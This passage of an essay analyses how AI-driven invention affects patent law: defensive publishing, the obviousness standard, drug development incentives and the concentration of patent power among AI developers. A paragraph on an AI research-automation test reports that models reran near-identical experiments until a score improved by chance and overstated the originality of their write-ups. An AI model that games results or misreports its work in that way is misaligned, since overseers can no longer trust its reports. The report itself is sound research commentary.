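The United States has since switched to first-inventor-to-file, so a leader can no longer overcome a rival's publication by proving that it made the invention earlier. AI also now makes it possible to publish without knowing how far the leader has progressed. A company that has fallen behind could ask a model for the most likely next steps in the field and publish them all.

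But AI also gives the leader a cheap defence. A model can draft a provisional application every time the leader makes progress, and filing each one costs $325 if the text is short. Mass disclosure would then work only against steps the leader hadn't yet taken, which the publisher would have to guess correctly.

### Patent, publish or keep quiet

Most companies that publish defensively have simpler reasons. Henkel and Pangerl found that 26 of the 37 companies in their sample did so at least occasionally, typically for less than a tenth of their inventions. These companies wanted to remain free to use an invention but didn't think excluding others was worth the cost of a patent. Many also published when they weren't sure an invention was patentable. *Defensive publishing by a leading firm* (Johnson, 2014) finds signs that the practice has become more common, especially because companies fear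 bad patents on software and business methods.

Eleven of the 37 companies sometimes filed a cheap national patent application just to have it published. The fee in Germany was €50, and one manager said, "You just send the whole junk to the patent office." Others described publishing where competitors wouldn't look, such as in a small Danish farming magazine or a journal in Kyrgyz. Most interviewees doubted that such a publication would hold up in court. A company might do something similar with a large database by hiding one valuable additive among a million useless ones.

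AI changes the choice between patenting, publishing and secrecy. Suppose a battery maker has a new coating process. The freedom to use it is worth $400,000, and being the only user is worth another $100,000. Infringement is hard to detect, so whoever patents the process has only a one in four chance of enforcing the patent. A patent costs $27,300 over its full term, based on the fees and legal prices given earlier, and a careful publication costs $1,000. The table uses a simplified version of Henkel and Pangerl's formulas that leaves out what rivals learn from reading the patent or publication. In the table, a rival who finds the process patents it if nobody has published it.

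| Choice | Value if a rival has a 10% chance of finding the process | Value if the chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | $397,700 | $397,700 |
| Publish | $399,000 | $399,000 |
| Keep secret | $480,000 | $320,000 |

A company does best to keep a process secret as long as rivals probably won't find it, and to publish once their chance of finding it exceeds about 50%. If AI makes it easy to rediscover inventions, companies should have more reason to publish them instead of keeping them secret.

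Cheaper drafting favors patenting. If AI did all the legal work for free, the patent would cost about $17,800 and be worth $407,200 to the company, more than publication would be. Publishing would then be best mainly for inventions that a company would gain almost nothing from owning.

Companies that make their money from something other than the technology they disclose have the strongest reason to publish on a large scale. In 1994 the drug company Merck worked with Washington University in St. Louis to create a public database of human gene sequences. Merck needed the sequences for its research and could still patent the drugs it developed with them. Similarly, a battery maker with the best factories could publish additives because it would profit from its batteries whichever additive turned out to be best.

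### Publish everything, then patent the best

A large company could also use disclosure to get patents, through Villasenor's scheme of publishing a huge database and patenting the best of it within the American grace period. In late 2023, a cloud server suitable for running the database rented for about $460 a month. The database wouldn't need to be well organized, because the company would use AI to search it.

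If the company publishes its 10,000 additives on January 4, 2027, it has until January 4, 2028 to test them and apply for patents on the best. Villasenor points out that older publications could still defeat these applications, and that the database can't block anyone who filed before it was published.

The company's own database might also count against it. The grace period protects an inventor from publications that came from the inventor. If no employee had read an additive's entry before it was published, the company would have trouble arguing that the entry came from the chemist it later names as the inventor. Having chemists read every entry before publication might reduce this risk.

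Rivals can read the database too. Under the USPTO's manual, examiners disregard a later publication of what the inventor had already published, but they can still use any variants it adds as prior art. A rival could therefore have an AI system publish ten close chemical relatives of every additive within a week. When the company applied for its patents eleven months later, an examiner might find its additives obvious because of those relatives. The company would also have lost its chance of a patent in Europe on the day it published.

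A company that could afford it would avoid most of these problems by filing before it publishes. At the fees given earlier, it could describe all 10,000 additives in provisional applications for $162,500 and publish the database the next day. Its filing date would come before the publication and any variants from rivals, and it would have twelve months to apply in Europe and China. The applications would still have to meet the conception and disclosure requirements.

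For about another $1.4 million, the company could patent its fifty favorite additives in the United States and keep those patents for their full term. But it would have to choose them within the year. If the best additive turned out in 2030 to be one it had passed over, competitors could use it in their batteries without paying the company.

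## If inventing machines are common, what stays patentable, and does it matter?

Once ordinary engineers use AI to find inventions, the law should refuse patents on most of what the AI finds easily. Many machine-written patents would then have no legal basis, although patents companies applied for before such tools were in common use would survive. Losing the others would probably do little harm in batteries or software, but it could do a lot in medicine, where somebody has to pay for clinical trials.

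### How judges decide what is obvious

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for obviousness in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). A judge or examiner determines what the prior art contains, how the claimed invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner in the field is. They then ask whether the differences would have been obvious to that practitioner just before the filing date. An applicant can help show that an invention was not obvious with evidence that it sold well, met a need that had gone unmet for years, succeeded where others had failed, or worked much better than expected.

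In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Court made the skilled person more capable. Teleflex had patented an adjustable gas pedal with an electronic sensor. Both parts already existed, and the Court thought an ordinary pedal designer would have seen the benefit of combining them. It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". If a problem has a limited number of known and predictable solutions, trying them can be obvious, provided the skilled person could reasonably expect success.

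Judges already assume that the skilled person has a modern laboratory. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026), a law review article on AI in drug discovery, cites *In re Kubin* (2009), in which the applicants claimed the gene for a known protein. The Federal Circuit held that the gene was obvious because standard cloning methods had become reliable enough to find it. Work can count as routine even if it takes a great deal of time and money.

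### Giving the skilled person a machine

The law professor Ryan Abbott applied the same reasoning to AI in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). Once researchers in a field normally use inventive machines, he argued, the skilled person should be someone who uses one, and later perhaps the machine itself. As the machines improve, fewer inventions will pass the test. He concluded that this "means the end of patents, at least as they are now". His book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) describes the extreme case, a superintelligent AI to which everything is obvious.

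According to *Ryan Abbott on Machines as IP* (2017), a post on the law blog Written Description, Abbott's main reason is that a standard based on unaided humans will produce too many patents once machines do the inventing. A battery additive might take a chemist a year to find without AI and an afternoon with it. If the law compares every applicant with a chemist without AI, anyone who rents a model can get patents for an afternoon's work.

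The change could also widen the range of documents that count against an applicant. Examiners can normally combine only documents from the invention's own field or ones relevant to the inventor's problem, because a human inventor would look there. An AI system can search everything, so *AI-Generated Inventions* suggests that this limit may no longer make sense. An examiner could then use a paper on dental cement to help show that a battery additive is obvious.

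The higher bar would apply to everyone, including inventors who don't use AI. A chemist who found an additive through two years of laboratory work could lose her patent because a colleague with an ordinary AI model would have found it too. Gill (2026), in *AI invention's patent paradox*, expects many more inventions but a smaller share that qualifies as inventive under patent law. He manages patents at Sisvel, which makes its money from licensing them, so this conclusion does not suit his employer.

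### What would happen to the 10,000 additives

If an ordinary battery chemist could ask a standard model for promising additives, get most of the 10,000 and reasonably expect them to work, the patents on them should fail. They should fail even if each additive was new, a person had read its description, and the application explained how to make it. The company would have to show that its additives went beyond what everyone else's tools could find.

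But the law judges each application by the skills that were ordinary when the company filed it. A court hearing a case in 2040 about an application filed in 2027 would still ask what was obvious to a skilled person in 2027. If the company has a model two years ahead of its competitors' models, it can apply for patents on everything the model finds before others commonly use models that good. Those patents would remain valid for their full term, although any student could find the same additives by 2030. Abbott's standard would work best against companies whose tools are no better than anyone else's, and those companies are the least likely to control a field.

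Somebody would also have to apply the standard to each patent. A rival would need evidence of what models could do on the filing date. One expert report might cover many similar additives, which would make gathering that evidence cheaper than testing whether each one works.

### Which machine?

Researchers in one field may use dozens of models, and small changes to a model's settings or training data can greatly affect what it proposes. Ni therefore doubts that anyone could identify the average model. The scholar Gurgula has proposed using the best available model instead, following a 1989 English ruling that gave the hypothetical research team the best available equipment. American law would probably not allow this, because the statute's standard is ordinary skill.

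The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Abbott suggests checking whether a standard machine can reproduce the invention without undue experimentation, but the result would depend on how many attempts the court allowed. Suppose the model names a particular additive in 1% of attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10% with ten attempts and about 95% with 300. Even then, the additive might appear among thousands of others that don't work.

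Hindsight is a worse problem for machines than for people. A model trained in 2031 may have read the 2027 patent application, so its ability to name the additive doesn't show that the additive was obvious. A lawyer who knows the answer can also write a question that leads to it. Ni reports that Haque, Rose and DeSetto suggest the USPTO keep copies of models indexed by month or even by day. An examiner could then question a model from just before the filing date. That model would not have been trained on the application, but the question would still need to be one that an ordinary chemist might have asked.

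Another objection, from Villasenor, is that the most advanced tools may be so expensive that only a few inventors have them, and that it would be wrong to judge everyone else by what those tools can do. This is a good argument against using the best model as the standard, but a weaker one against using widely available models, which battery makers can now rent from several developers.

Secret data could instead lower the bar. Prior art doesn't include a drug company's confidential test results, so the skilled person's model would have to work without them. Ni points out that molecules found with such data may look surprising even though the company found them quite easily. A company with a large private database could therefore keep getting patents on routine discoveries after its competitors no longer could.

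These difficulties make the standard hard to apply precisely, but they don't justify assuming that the skilled person has no AI. Courts can accept that a biologist would use a centrifuge without first identifying the average centrifuge. A judge would probably hear experts describe how people in the field worked at the time and use that testimony to decide whether the invention would have been obvious.

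The description of the skilled person may also matter less than Abbott supposes. Written Description (2018) agrees that the obviousness standard should adjust as computers change the cost of inventing, but notes that few cases depend on how skilled the hypothetical person is. AI might therefore affect more cases through arguments about which documents a researcher would have combined and whether the result was predictable.

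### Where the law stood in 2026

The Federal Circuit moved towards Abbott's position in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a case about devices that monitor the heart. It accepted that the skilled person could apply machine learning beyond the exact uses described in the earlier documents. Ni reads this as giving the skilled person access to machine learning algorithms. But the case concerned machine learning as part of a product, so the court didn't have to decide whether the skilled person may also ask an AI to invent the product.

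The USPTO asked the public in 2024 how AI should affect the skilled person. Amgen answered that a person with AI would have extraordinary skill, not the ordinary skill that the law requires. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, told the agency that the use of AI in drug discovery was recent and highly experimental. Both have an interest in keeping patents easy to get, and PhRMA's argument gets weaker as more companies adopt the tools. According to the law firm Finnegan, the agency had issued no guidance on AI and obviousness by June 29, 2025.

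The agency's 2025 guidance on inventorship may make the industry's position harder to defend. If AI counts as ordinary laboratory equipment when a company names its inventors, it is hard to see why the skilled person shouldn't have it too.

Commentators increasingly expect the bar for patentability to rise but disagree about how far. Perritt (2026) reports that AI models such as Claude can analyse obviousness nearly as competently as a patent examiner, and thinks the standard may need to be fundamentally reconsidered. Sterne Kessler's *Intellectual Property Challenges in AI Driven Drug Discovery* warns that work that used to be innovative may become routine optimization. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) expected the first lawsuits over AI-generated drugs in two or three years, and these should give clearer answers.

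### What would still be patentable

An AI system that lists a molecule doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to expect the molecule to work. Gill imagines a model narrowing 100,000 possible solutions to a short list that a laboratory can easily test. If the model is good at predicting which solutions will succeed, the one that works may be too obvious to patent, but it may still deserve a patent if the predictions are little better than guesses. Inventions will therefore probably stay patentable longest in fields where experimental results are hard to predict, as they often are in medicine.

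An applicant can also show that an invention works much better than expected. If standard models predicted that an additive would extend a battery's life by 10%, but the additive doubles it, the applicant has a reasonable case. Sterne Kessler recommends comparing an invention with similar candidates that a computer would have suggested. However, the law professor Mark Lemley argues that a surprising result shouldn't rescue something that researchers already had good reason to try and expected to succeed.

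Other evidence that has traditionally helped applicants will become weaker. If five companies with similar models find the same drug within a few months, none of them can easily argue that the others had tried and failed. A need that had gone unmet for decades is also weaker evidence that an invention was difficult if a new tool suddenly allowed everyone to meet it.

Companies will use better AI to attempt harder problems, so some inventions should always be beyond the ordinary tools. But Gill notes that these inventions may have no human inventor. If a company's private model solves a problem that standard models can't, and its scientists only asked the question and checked the answer, the solution may be inventive enough to patent but have no one who can legally claim it. If the inventiveness and inventorship rules were both strictly applied, patents would remain mainly for inventions to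 which people contributed something substantial. But the inventorship rule is so rarely enforced that many companies could name a scientist and get the patent anyway.

### The drugs nobody develops

A field without patents isn't necessarily worse off, because anyone can use its inventions for free. The strongest case for concern comes from medicine. Roin (2009) argues in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* that the idea for a drug is worth little to patients until someone proves the drug safe and effective. The company that develops a drug spends hundreds of millions of dollars on trials, while generic manufacturers can rely on its results to get their copies approved. Patents give the developer an average of ten to fourteen years before those copies arrive.

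Patent law doesn't account for these costs. A drug can lose its chance of a patent because a university scientist mentioned it in an article, or because a company listed it in an overly broad application and later dropped it. Roin finds the obviousness rule even stranger, because the drugs that look most likely to work are often the hardest to patent. Better AI would make this worse, because a standard model's correct prediction that a molecule will treat a disease is a good reason to start a trial, but also evidence that the drug is too obvious for the patent that would pay for the trial.

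The table shows why discovering drugs for free wouldn't solve the problem. It assumes trials cost $100 million per candidate, and that a successful drug earns $150 million a year until generic copies arrive and nothing afterwards. Ni cites PhRMA's figure that 12% of candidates that enter trials win approval in the United States. The last column shows what would happen if AI helped companies choose better candidates. The figures are averages per candidate and ignore interest.

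| Years before generic copies | Profit if 12% of candidates succeed | Profit if 25% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –$100 million | –$100 million |
| 5 | –$10 million | $88 million |
| 12 | $116 million | $350 million |

Discovery costs don't appear in the calculation, so cutting them to zero doesn't change the result. Better predictions help much more. With a success rate of 25%, five years of protection would be enough to make the trials worthwhile.

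These periods matter because US law already protects new drugs from copies even without a patent, generally for about five years for a new small-molecule drug and twelve for a biological medicine such as an antibody. Roin thought the protection available in 2009 was rarely long enough, but Congress added the twelve-year rule for biological medicines the following year. A collapse in patenting would therefore threaten small-molecule drugs more than biological medicines.

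Roin reports that companies check whether their drug candidates are patentable at least three times before clinical trials and often abandon promising ones with weak patent protection. In conference slides, Roin (2012) lists rejected patent applications for treatments for diabetes, strokes, tuberculosis and malaria. He adds that such rejections become visible only when the applicant appeals, so there are probably many more.

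This is good evidence that patentability affects what companies develop, but it doesn't show how much patients lose. Roin himself says nobody can know how many of the abandoned drugs would have been valuable. Many would have failed in trials, and a company that drops one molecule can often develop a similar one that it can patent. But if AI made a whole family of molecules obvious, the company might not have a patentable substitute.

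### The warnings of autumn 2026

On October 20, 2026, Quinn warned in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could help deliver new medicines while weakening the economic foundation for discovering them. A month later, in *AI and Drug Patents*, Quinn discussed "super-fast followers", competitors that could quickly analyse a published invention and file patent applications on related drugs. A drug company's application often becomes public long before its trials have finished, and a rival could then use AI to search for similar molecules that the claims don't cover.

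A higher obviousness bar would make this strategy less attractive. If any chemist with a standard model could find the related molecules, the follower shouldn't be able to patent them either. It could still sell one that fell outside the original claims, but it would normally have to run its own trials because its drug would be different. Without a patent, it would then have the same difficulty recovering its costs as the company it was following.

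Mass disclosure is a more lasting threat. The bar for obviousness may differ from field to field, and courts can adjust it, but nobody can withdraw a publication once it becomes prior art. A group that wanted to keep medicines affordable could publish millions of promising molecules and then find that no company would test them.

### The government's unused patents

The United States has some experience with inventions that no company could own. Before the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the federal government kept the patents on much of the research it funded and offered companies only non-exclusive licences. A company that spent millions turning such an invention into a product couldn't stop a competitor from getting a licence too. According to government figures quoted in *AI-Generated Inventions*, fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents held by federal agencies had been licensed, compared with 25–30%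 of the patents that the government let companies keep.

The 1980 law allowed universities to patent government-funded inventions and license them exclusively. University patenting and licensing income then rose. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman cite this history to support allowing patents on inventions made by AI, because these too will need investment before anyone can sell them.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ownership. Companies had most reason to keep the inventions they already expected to use, so the government may have ended up with many inventions that had little commercial value. Companies could also have used a patented invention without asking for a license, so the lack of a license doesn't prove that an invention went unused. Part of the rise in licensing income after 1980 may have come from universities starting to charge for things companies used to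 get for free.

Even with these problems, the history is relevant to AI. An AI developer that proposes thousands of molecules but makes no drugs is in much the same position as a university. It needs another company to develop the molecules, and that company will want some assurance that competitors can't copy the result.

### Where a missing patent does less harm

Some inventions need almost no further investment. If an AI system finds a better way to schedule a factory's machines, other factories can adopt it at once. De Rassenfosse and his co-authors accept that competition would then pass the whole benefit on to consumers, but they still worry that without patents, whoever finds such a method may keep it secret.

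Battery additives are closer to this case than to drugs. At the earlier figure of $5,000 per test, a battery maker could test the 200 best candidates for $1 million. If the winner adds one dollar of profit to each of 10 million packs a year, the company recovers that cost in about five weeks. A competitor would need longer than that to analyse the battery, change its own production and get its customers' approval. The answer would be different for an additive that needed a new factory, especially if competitors could copy the factory cheaply.

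A company that both invents and manufactures can often profit from being first. Patents matter more when one company invents something and another has to develop it, because the inventor can't safely describe an unprotected idea to a potential buyer. Studies cited in *AI-Generated Inventions* found that owners sell about 12–16% of US patents at some point. AI could increase that share if some companies specialize in inventing and others in making products.

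The study of court decisions discussed earlier also suggests that the loss of patents could help later inventors in electronics and computing. Medical instruments are a difficult case because later inventors gained there too, but new devices can need expensive testing.

Even in medicine, losing the patent on a molecule wouldn't always mean losing every patent. Quinn (2026) notes in *From Molecule to Medicine* that some of the most important technical problems appear only as development advances. A company that discovers in trials that a drug breaks down in the stomach may be able to patent a coating that protects it. This gives the company some reason to continue development, but a generic manufacturer that finds another coating can still sell the drug.

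It is less clear whether companies would build inventing machines if nobody could patent the inventions. OpenAI and Anthropic have built powerful models with very few patents, and they earn money by selling access. But some of their customers pay for that access because they hope to patent the results. A drug company would probably pay less for a list of molecules it couldn't patent.

### If every useful compound were already known

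De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman imagine an extreme case in which everyone knew, or could cheaply find out, every chemical compound that might have medical benefits. Nobody could invent a new drug, and there would be no reason to reward anyone for trying. But testing each compound in people would still cost millions, and no company would pay for the tests if its competitors could sell the drug as soon as it was proved to work.

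In that world, the paper suggests, a company might need an exclusive right to test and sell a compound that it hadn't invented. The government couldn't give this right to the first company to file, because an AI system could apply for every compound on the first day. The government would need another way to choose, such as an auction.

They call the example artificial, but it separates finding an invention from developing it, which patents currently reward together. AI has made finding inventions much cheaper but has done less to cut the cost of developing them. A public list of every useful battery additive would be mostly good news, because manufacturers could afford to test the best ones and would compete to use them. A similar list of drugs could leave many of them untested unless the protection for clinical trials lasted longer or the trials became much cheaper.

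The paper also mentions an exception, which it describes as hard to imagine. An AI system might one day be able to explain, at no cost, exactly how to adapt, manufacture and market a new product. Companies would then need much less protection for any of these steps. For drugs, though, this would help only if regulators accepted the system's predictions in place of at least some trials.

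## Would patents concentrate power if AI automates research?

Patents could turn a few months' lead in AI into control over some technologies for up to twenty years. The danger is greatest where inventions stay useful for a long time, as drugs do, and where rival AI systems would make the same inventions. But patents only work if governments enforce them, and an AI developer's computing power and private models would probably give it more control than its patents would.

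### Expensive to build, cheap to run

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman treat an inventing machine and everything it invents as one "mega invention". The machine costs a lot to build, but each invention after that costs almost nothing. If the law allows a patent on each invention, the owner of the most productive machine gets the most patents. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on a machine, and one machine finds 10,000 useful additives while the other finds 1,000. The first company has paid $100,000 per invention and the second $1 million.

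After the good ideas run out, the owner of an inventing machine may go on to patent inventions of very little value, only because a bigger portfolio brings more market power. If companies specialize in either inventing or manufacturing, many manufacturers might depend on licences from a few inventing companies, which could spend the royalties on better inventing machines.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, also warns that machines capable of automating science could concentrate scientific power. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the risk of a few leaders having exclusive access to very capable AI systems, a danger that would exist even without patents.

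### Two developers and one list of additives

The number of patents a developer gains from a lead depends on how similar the leading AI systems are. Suppose developers A and B each have a system that can find all 10,000 electrolyte additives. Each tests 1,000 additives a month and files patent applications on them, and A starts three months before B.

If both systems work through the candidates in the same order, A files on every additive three months before B and gets all 10,000 patents. A one-day lead would give the same result, because the patent goes to whoever files first. B can win some patents only by working faster. At twice A's speed, B would catch up three months after starting, at the 6,000th additive, and would file first on the remaining 4,000.

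Now suppose the systems search independently, and each has a 10% chance every month of finding each additive it hasn't found yet. A finds 27% of the additives during its three-month head start. After that, each remaining additive is as likely to go to B as to A, so A ends up with 64% and B with 36%. If they had started together and one system were twice as fast, the faster one would get about two thirds.

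| A's lead | A's share if both search in the same order | A's share if they search independently |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 100% | 50% |
| Three months | 100% | 64% |
| Twelve months | 100% | 86% |

Real systems would fall in between. Models trained on the same papers will propose many of the same molecules, while private test data will lead them to different ones. If the systems found half of the additives in the same order and the other half in independent orders, a three-month lead would give A 82% of the patents.

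If companies A and B use similar AI systems for chemistry research, both may find the same inventions, and A could get all the patents by filing first. Those patents would be easier to challenge, because US courts can treat independent invention at almost the same time as evidence that an invention was obvious. B could use its own search records to show that its system had reached the same results. A would answer that only two companies in the world had such systems when it filed, so an ordinary chemist couldn't have done the same.

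### What B doesn't know

Patent offices keep A's applications confidential for 18 months, so B wouldn't know it was losing. In the same-order case, B would finish its list five months before A's first application became public. By then, B would have paid to test 10,000 additives and file applications on them, and it would get no patents.

If applications became public immediately, B could see which additives A had covered and start from the other end of the list. A would keep the 3,000 it had already filed on, and the two would split the other 7,000, so secrecy deprives B of 3,500 patents. B could start at the other end anyway if it suspected it was behind, but the candidates there are probably the least valuable.

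When the two developers search independently, secrecy doesn't change how many patents each gets. It mostly causes waste, because each keeps testing additives the other has already claimed. A would also find it harder to sell licences early, because neither developer can be sure which of its own applications will succeed.

B might publish its additives instead of patenting them. If it published each one only after testing it, A would have just as many patents as before. In the same-order case, A would already have filed for patents on everything B published. In the independent case, A would still get 64%, and the other 36% would be free for everyone to use.

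B could block many more of A's patents by publishing before it tests anything, because a model can describe an additive in seconds, while testing one takes months. On the day it started, B could publish descriptions of all 7,000 additives A hadn't reached, leaving A with 3,000 patents and perhaps some narrower ones on mixtures and uses. A could prevent this by filing provisional applications on the whole untested list when it started, which would cost $162,500 at the fees given earlier. If those applications described the additives well enough, A's three-month lead would again be decisive.

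### How long are the leads?

A lead of three months is realistic. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long it took models that anyone can download to match the best closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a typical gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

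The leading closed models are even closer together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's just behind. The gap between closed and downloadable models also varies by field. In cybersecurity, they put the downloadable models six to seven months behind. A battery maker would need to know the gap in chemistry, which could be different.

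These figures start from the day a model became public. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters for patents because a developer can invent with a model it hasn't released. If it used the model privately for six months and others needed three more months after its release to catch up, its lead would be nine months, which would give it 81% of the additives in the independent case.

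Leads could also grow if one company automated AI research before the others, since its models would then improve faster. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested how close this is. They asked two models to invent a new training technique, gave each 3,000 hours of processor time, and compared the results with a recently published human technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups overstated how original the results were.

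Owen and Bye conclude that AI was still far from automating AI research but improving exceptionally fast. Newer models did better on their test, though they had probably read about the technique during training. The test covered a single problem, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, reports that in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, Google lists its own thresholds for automating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

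Companies are trying to automate research. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the business plan in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public centers on AI that improves AI. The company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

AI could automate much of the work in another field before it automates AI research. GPT-5 has already designed tens of thousands of protein experiments for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory. A company could therefore build a large patent portfolio in batteries or proteins while people still did most of the difficult work on AI itself.

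### What AI developers own and promise

OpenAI and Anthropic file few patent applications. According to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, OpenAI's patents cover product features such as image generation and text editing rather than the basic design of its models.

PatentVest, a company that sells patent analysis, found that Anthropic owned about seventeen patent families and had bought nearly all of them. Some of the oldest came from IBM and predate Anthropic. GreyB's *Anthropic Patents* (2026) counts 39 patents and applications, which is consistent with PatentVest's figure because one family can contain several. Companies often buy old patents to defend themselves against lawsuits.

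Google has many more patents but has used them cautiously in AI. Since 2019 it has held a US patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, but it isn't known to have sued any of the competitors that depend on it. In 2013 Google promised not to use certain patents against open-source software unless somebody attacked Google first.

Chinese companies range from Tencent, which owns many patents, to DeepSeek, which appears to own none. Alibaba has released many of its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also licenses Alibaba's patents on those models to users. This makes the models legally safer to use, but the licence doesn't cover anything Alibaba might invent with them.

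OpenAI has made the broadest promise, saying in *Our approach to patents* (2025) that it will use its patents only defensively. The wording would cover a patent on a battery additive as well as one on a chatbot. But the promise doesn't protect anyone who threatens OpenAI with a claim, helps someone else do so, or engages "in activities that harm us or our users".

MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) describes the exceptions to OpenAI's patent promise as very broad. For example, a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers arguably harms it. The promise also doesn't mention what happens if OpenAI sells a patent to a company that has made no such promise.

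Courts have little experience with patent pledges. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a legal article, describes Moderna's British dispute with Pfizer and BioNTech over vaccine patents as the first time judges analysed one. The law professor Shubha Ghosh thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's pledge has any legal force, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*. He adds that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts.

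Today's patent holdings mostly show how these companies protect their AI systems, so they are weaker evidence of what the companies would do with 10,000 valuable molecules. A training method is easy to hide in a data centre, and a patent would reveal it to competitors who could copy it undetected. A molecule on sale is much harder to keep secret, so a patent on it is worth more.

### When secrets stop working

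Most companies have traditionally relied on other kinds of protection more than on patents. In 1994, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed managers of 1,478 American research laboratories in manufacturing. On average, the managers said that being first to market had effectively protected 53% of their new products, secrecy 51% and patents 35%. The share for patents was higher in medical equipment (55%) and drugs (50%).

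Edwin Mansfield's 1986 survey of 100 manufacturers also found large differences between industries. Managers said that without patents they wouldn't have developed 60% of their recent pharmaceutical inventions or 38% of their chemical ones. In motor vehicles and office equipment the figure was zero.

AI could make companies' two favorite alternatives to patents, being first to market and keeping inventions secret, less useful. A company gains less from being first if rivals need three months to catch up instead of three years. Trade secret law allows anyone to discover a secret independently, and a good model makes this easier. The old surveys may therefore understate how much companies will want patents once their competitors can also use AI to invent.

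Secrecy also makes licensing harder for a company that invents but doesn't manufacture. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman point out that buyers can't look for an invention they have never heard of, so the owner has to find every buyer itself. They cite research showing that licensing deals happened sooner once the United States began publishing patent applications 18 months after filing. An AI developer with thousands of additives to license would get free advertising from the publication of its applications.

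### What are twenty years worth?

A patent on an invention that is soon outdated is worth little, however long the patent lasts. Suppose an additive earns its owner $10 million in its first year, and its earnings then fall as better additives appear. The table shows its total earnings over twenty years and how much of that comes after the patent is granted, ignoring interest.

| Yearly fall in earnings | Total over 20 years | Earned after a grant at one year | Earned after a grant at three years |
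|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $88 million | $78 million | $61 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 90% | $11 million | $1.1 million | $11,000 |

The owner can't sue anyone before the patent is granted, though it can sometimes collect royalties later for the period between publication and grant. In the last row, a patent that took three years to obtain would protect less income than the $17,760 it cost in official fees. A fast grant is therefore very valuable in such a field. Some of OpenAI's first patents took only nine or ten months, according to The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024).

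Faster research should move many technologies down this table. But a drug can sell for decades after its discovery, and a battery maker that has spent years getting customers to approve one chemistry won't change it every few months. Some inventions also remain useful because later ones build on them. Researchers described the transformer in 2017, and the best language models still use it. A developer that wanted lasting control would therefore look for inventions that every later product needs.

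### Computing power, laboratories and customers

Patents are cheap compared with AI developers' other spending. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The official fees for 10,000 US patents over their full term come to about $178 million, or 0.14% of that cash. The company could easily afford a portfolio that size, but its spending suggests that it considers computing power far more important than patents.

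A shortage of computing power can hold back a company that has an excellent model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it couldn't meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It still planned to release the model for others to run on their own machines. A patent owner could sue those users, but patents would not have given Moonshot the chips it needed to serve more subscribers.

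The leading American developers depend on others too. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Anthropic gets much of its computing power from customers who also compete with it. These suppliers could pressure Anthropic whether or not it had patents.

In fields such as batteries and drugs, laboratories may be the scarce resource, because candidates are easy to propose but slow to test. Test results, including failures, help train the next model, and a company can keep them secret for as long as it likes. A firm with many laboratories and a slightly worse model might well find more useful additives than a firm with the best model and no laboratory. Control over customers can matter even more, as the Bell telephone patents showed.

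Unlike all of these, patents can outlast a company's lead. A company has to keep buying chips, running experiments and winning customers to stay ahead. If it falls behind in 2029, its 2027 patents still stop the rivals that overtook it from using the patented additives, even if those rivals discovered them independently. It can also sell the patents. Patents are therefore more useful for keeping what a lead has already produced than for getting ahead in AI.

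Whoever controls a company also controls its patents in practice, so a few people could decide who may use thousands of inventions. For example, Tsai quotes a report that Anthropic's seven co-founders will keep 50.1% of the shareholder votes, while a separate trust will appoint a majority of the board.

### A patent needs a state behind it

An AI developer can on its own cut off a customer's access to its model. To stop a factory from using a patented additive, the developer needs a court order, which applies only in that court's country. If the developer has patents only in the United States, a Chinese manufacturer can use all 10,000 additives in batteries for every market outside the US.

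The same product can therefore face competition years earlier in one place than in another. Cheaper copies of the drugs Humira, Enbrel and Eliquis reached Europe an average of 7.7 years before their expected arrival in the United States, according to figures cited in a student essay for Georgetown University's law school (Rai Hasen Masoud, 2026).

Patents on research methods are especially easy to avoid by working abroad. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that bringing information into the United States doesn't infringe a US patent on the method that produced it. A company could therefore run a patented AI research method on servers abroad and send the results home without infringing the US patent. It would still infringe a US patent on a molecule if it made that molecule in the United States.

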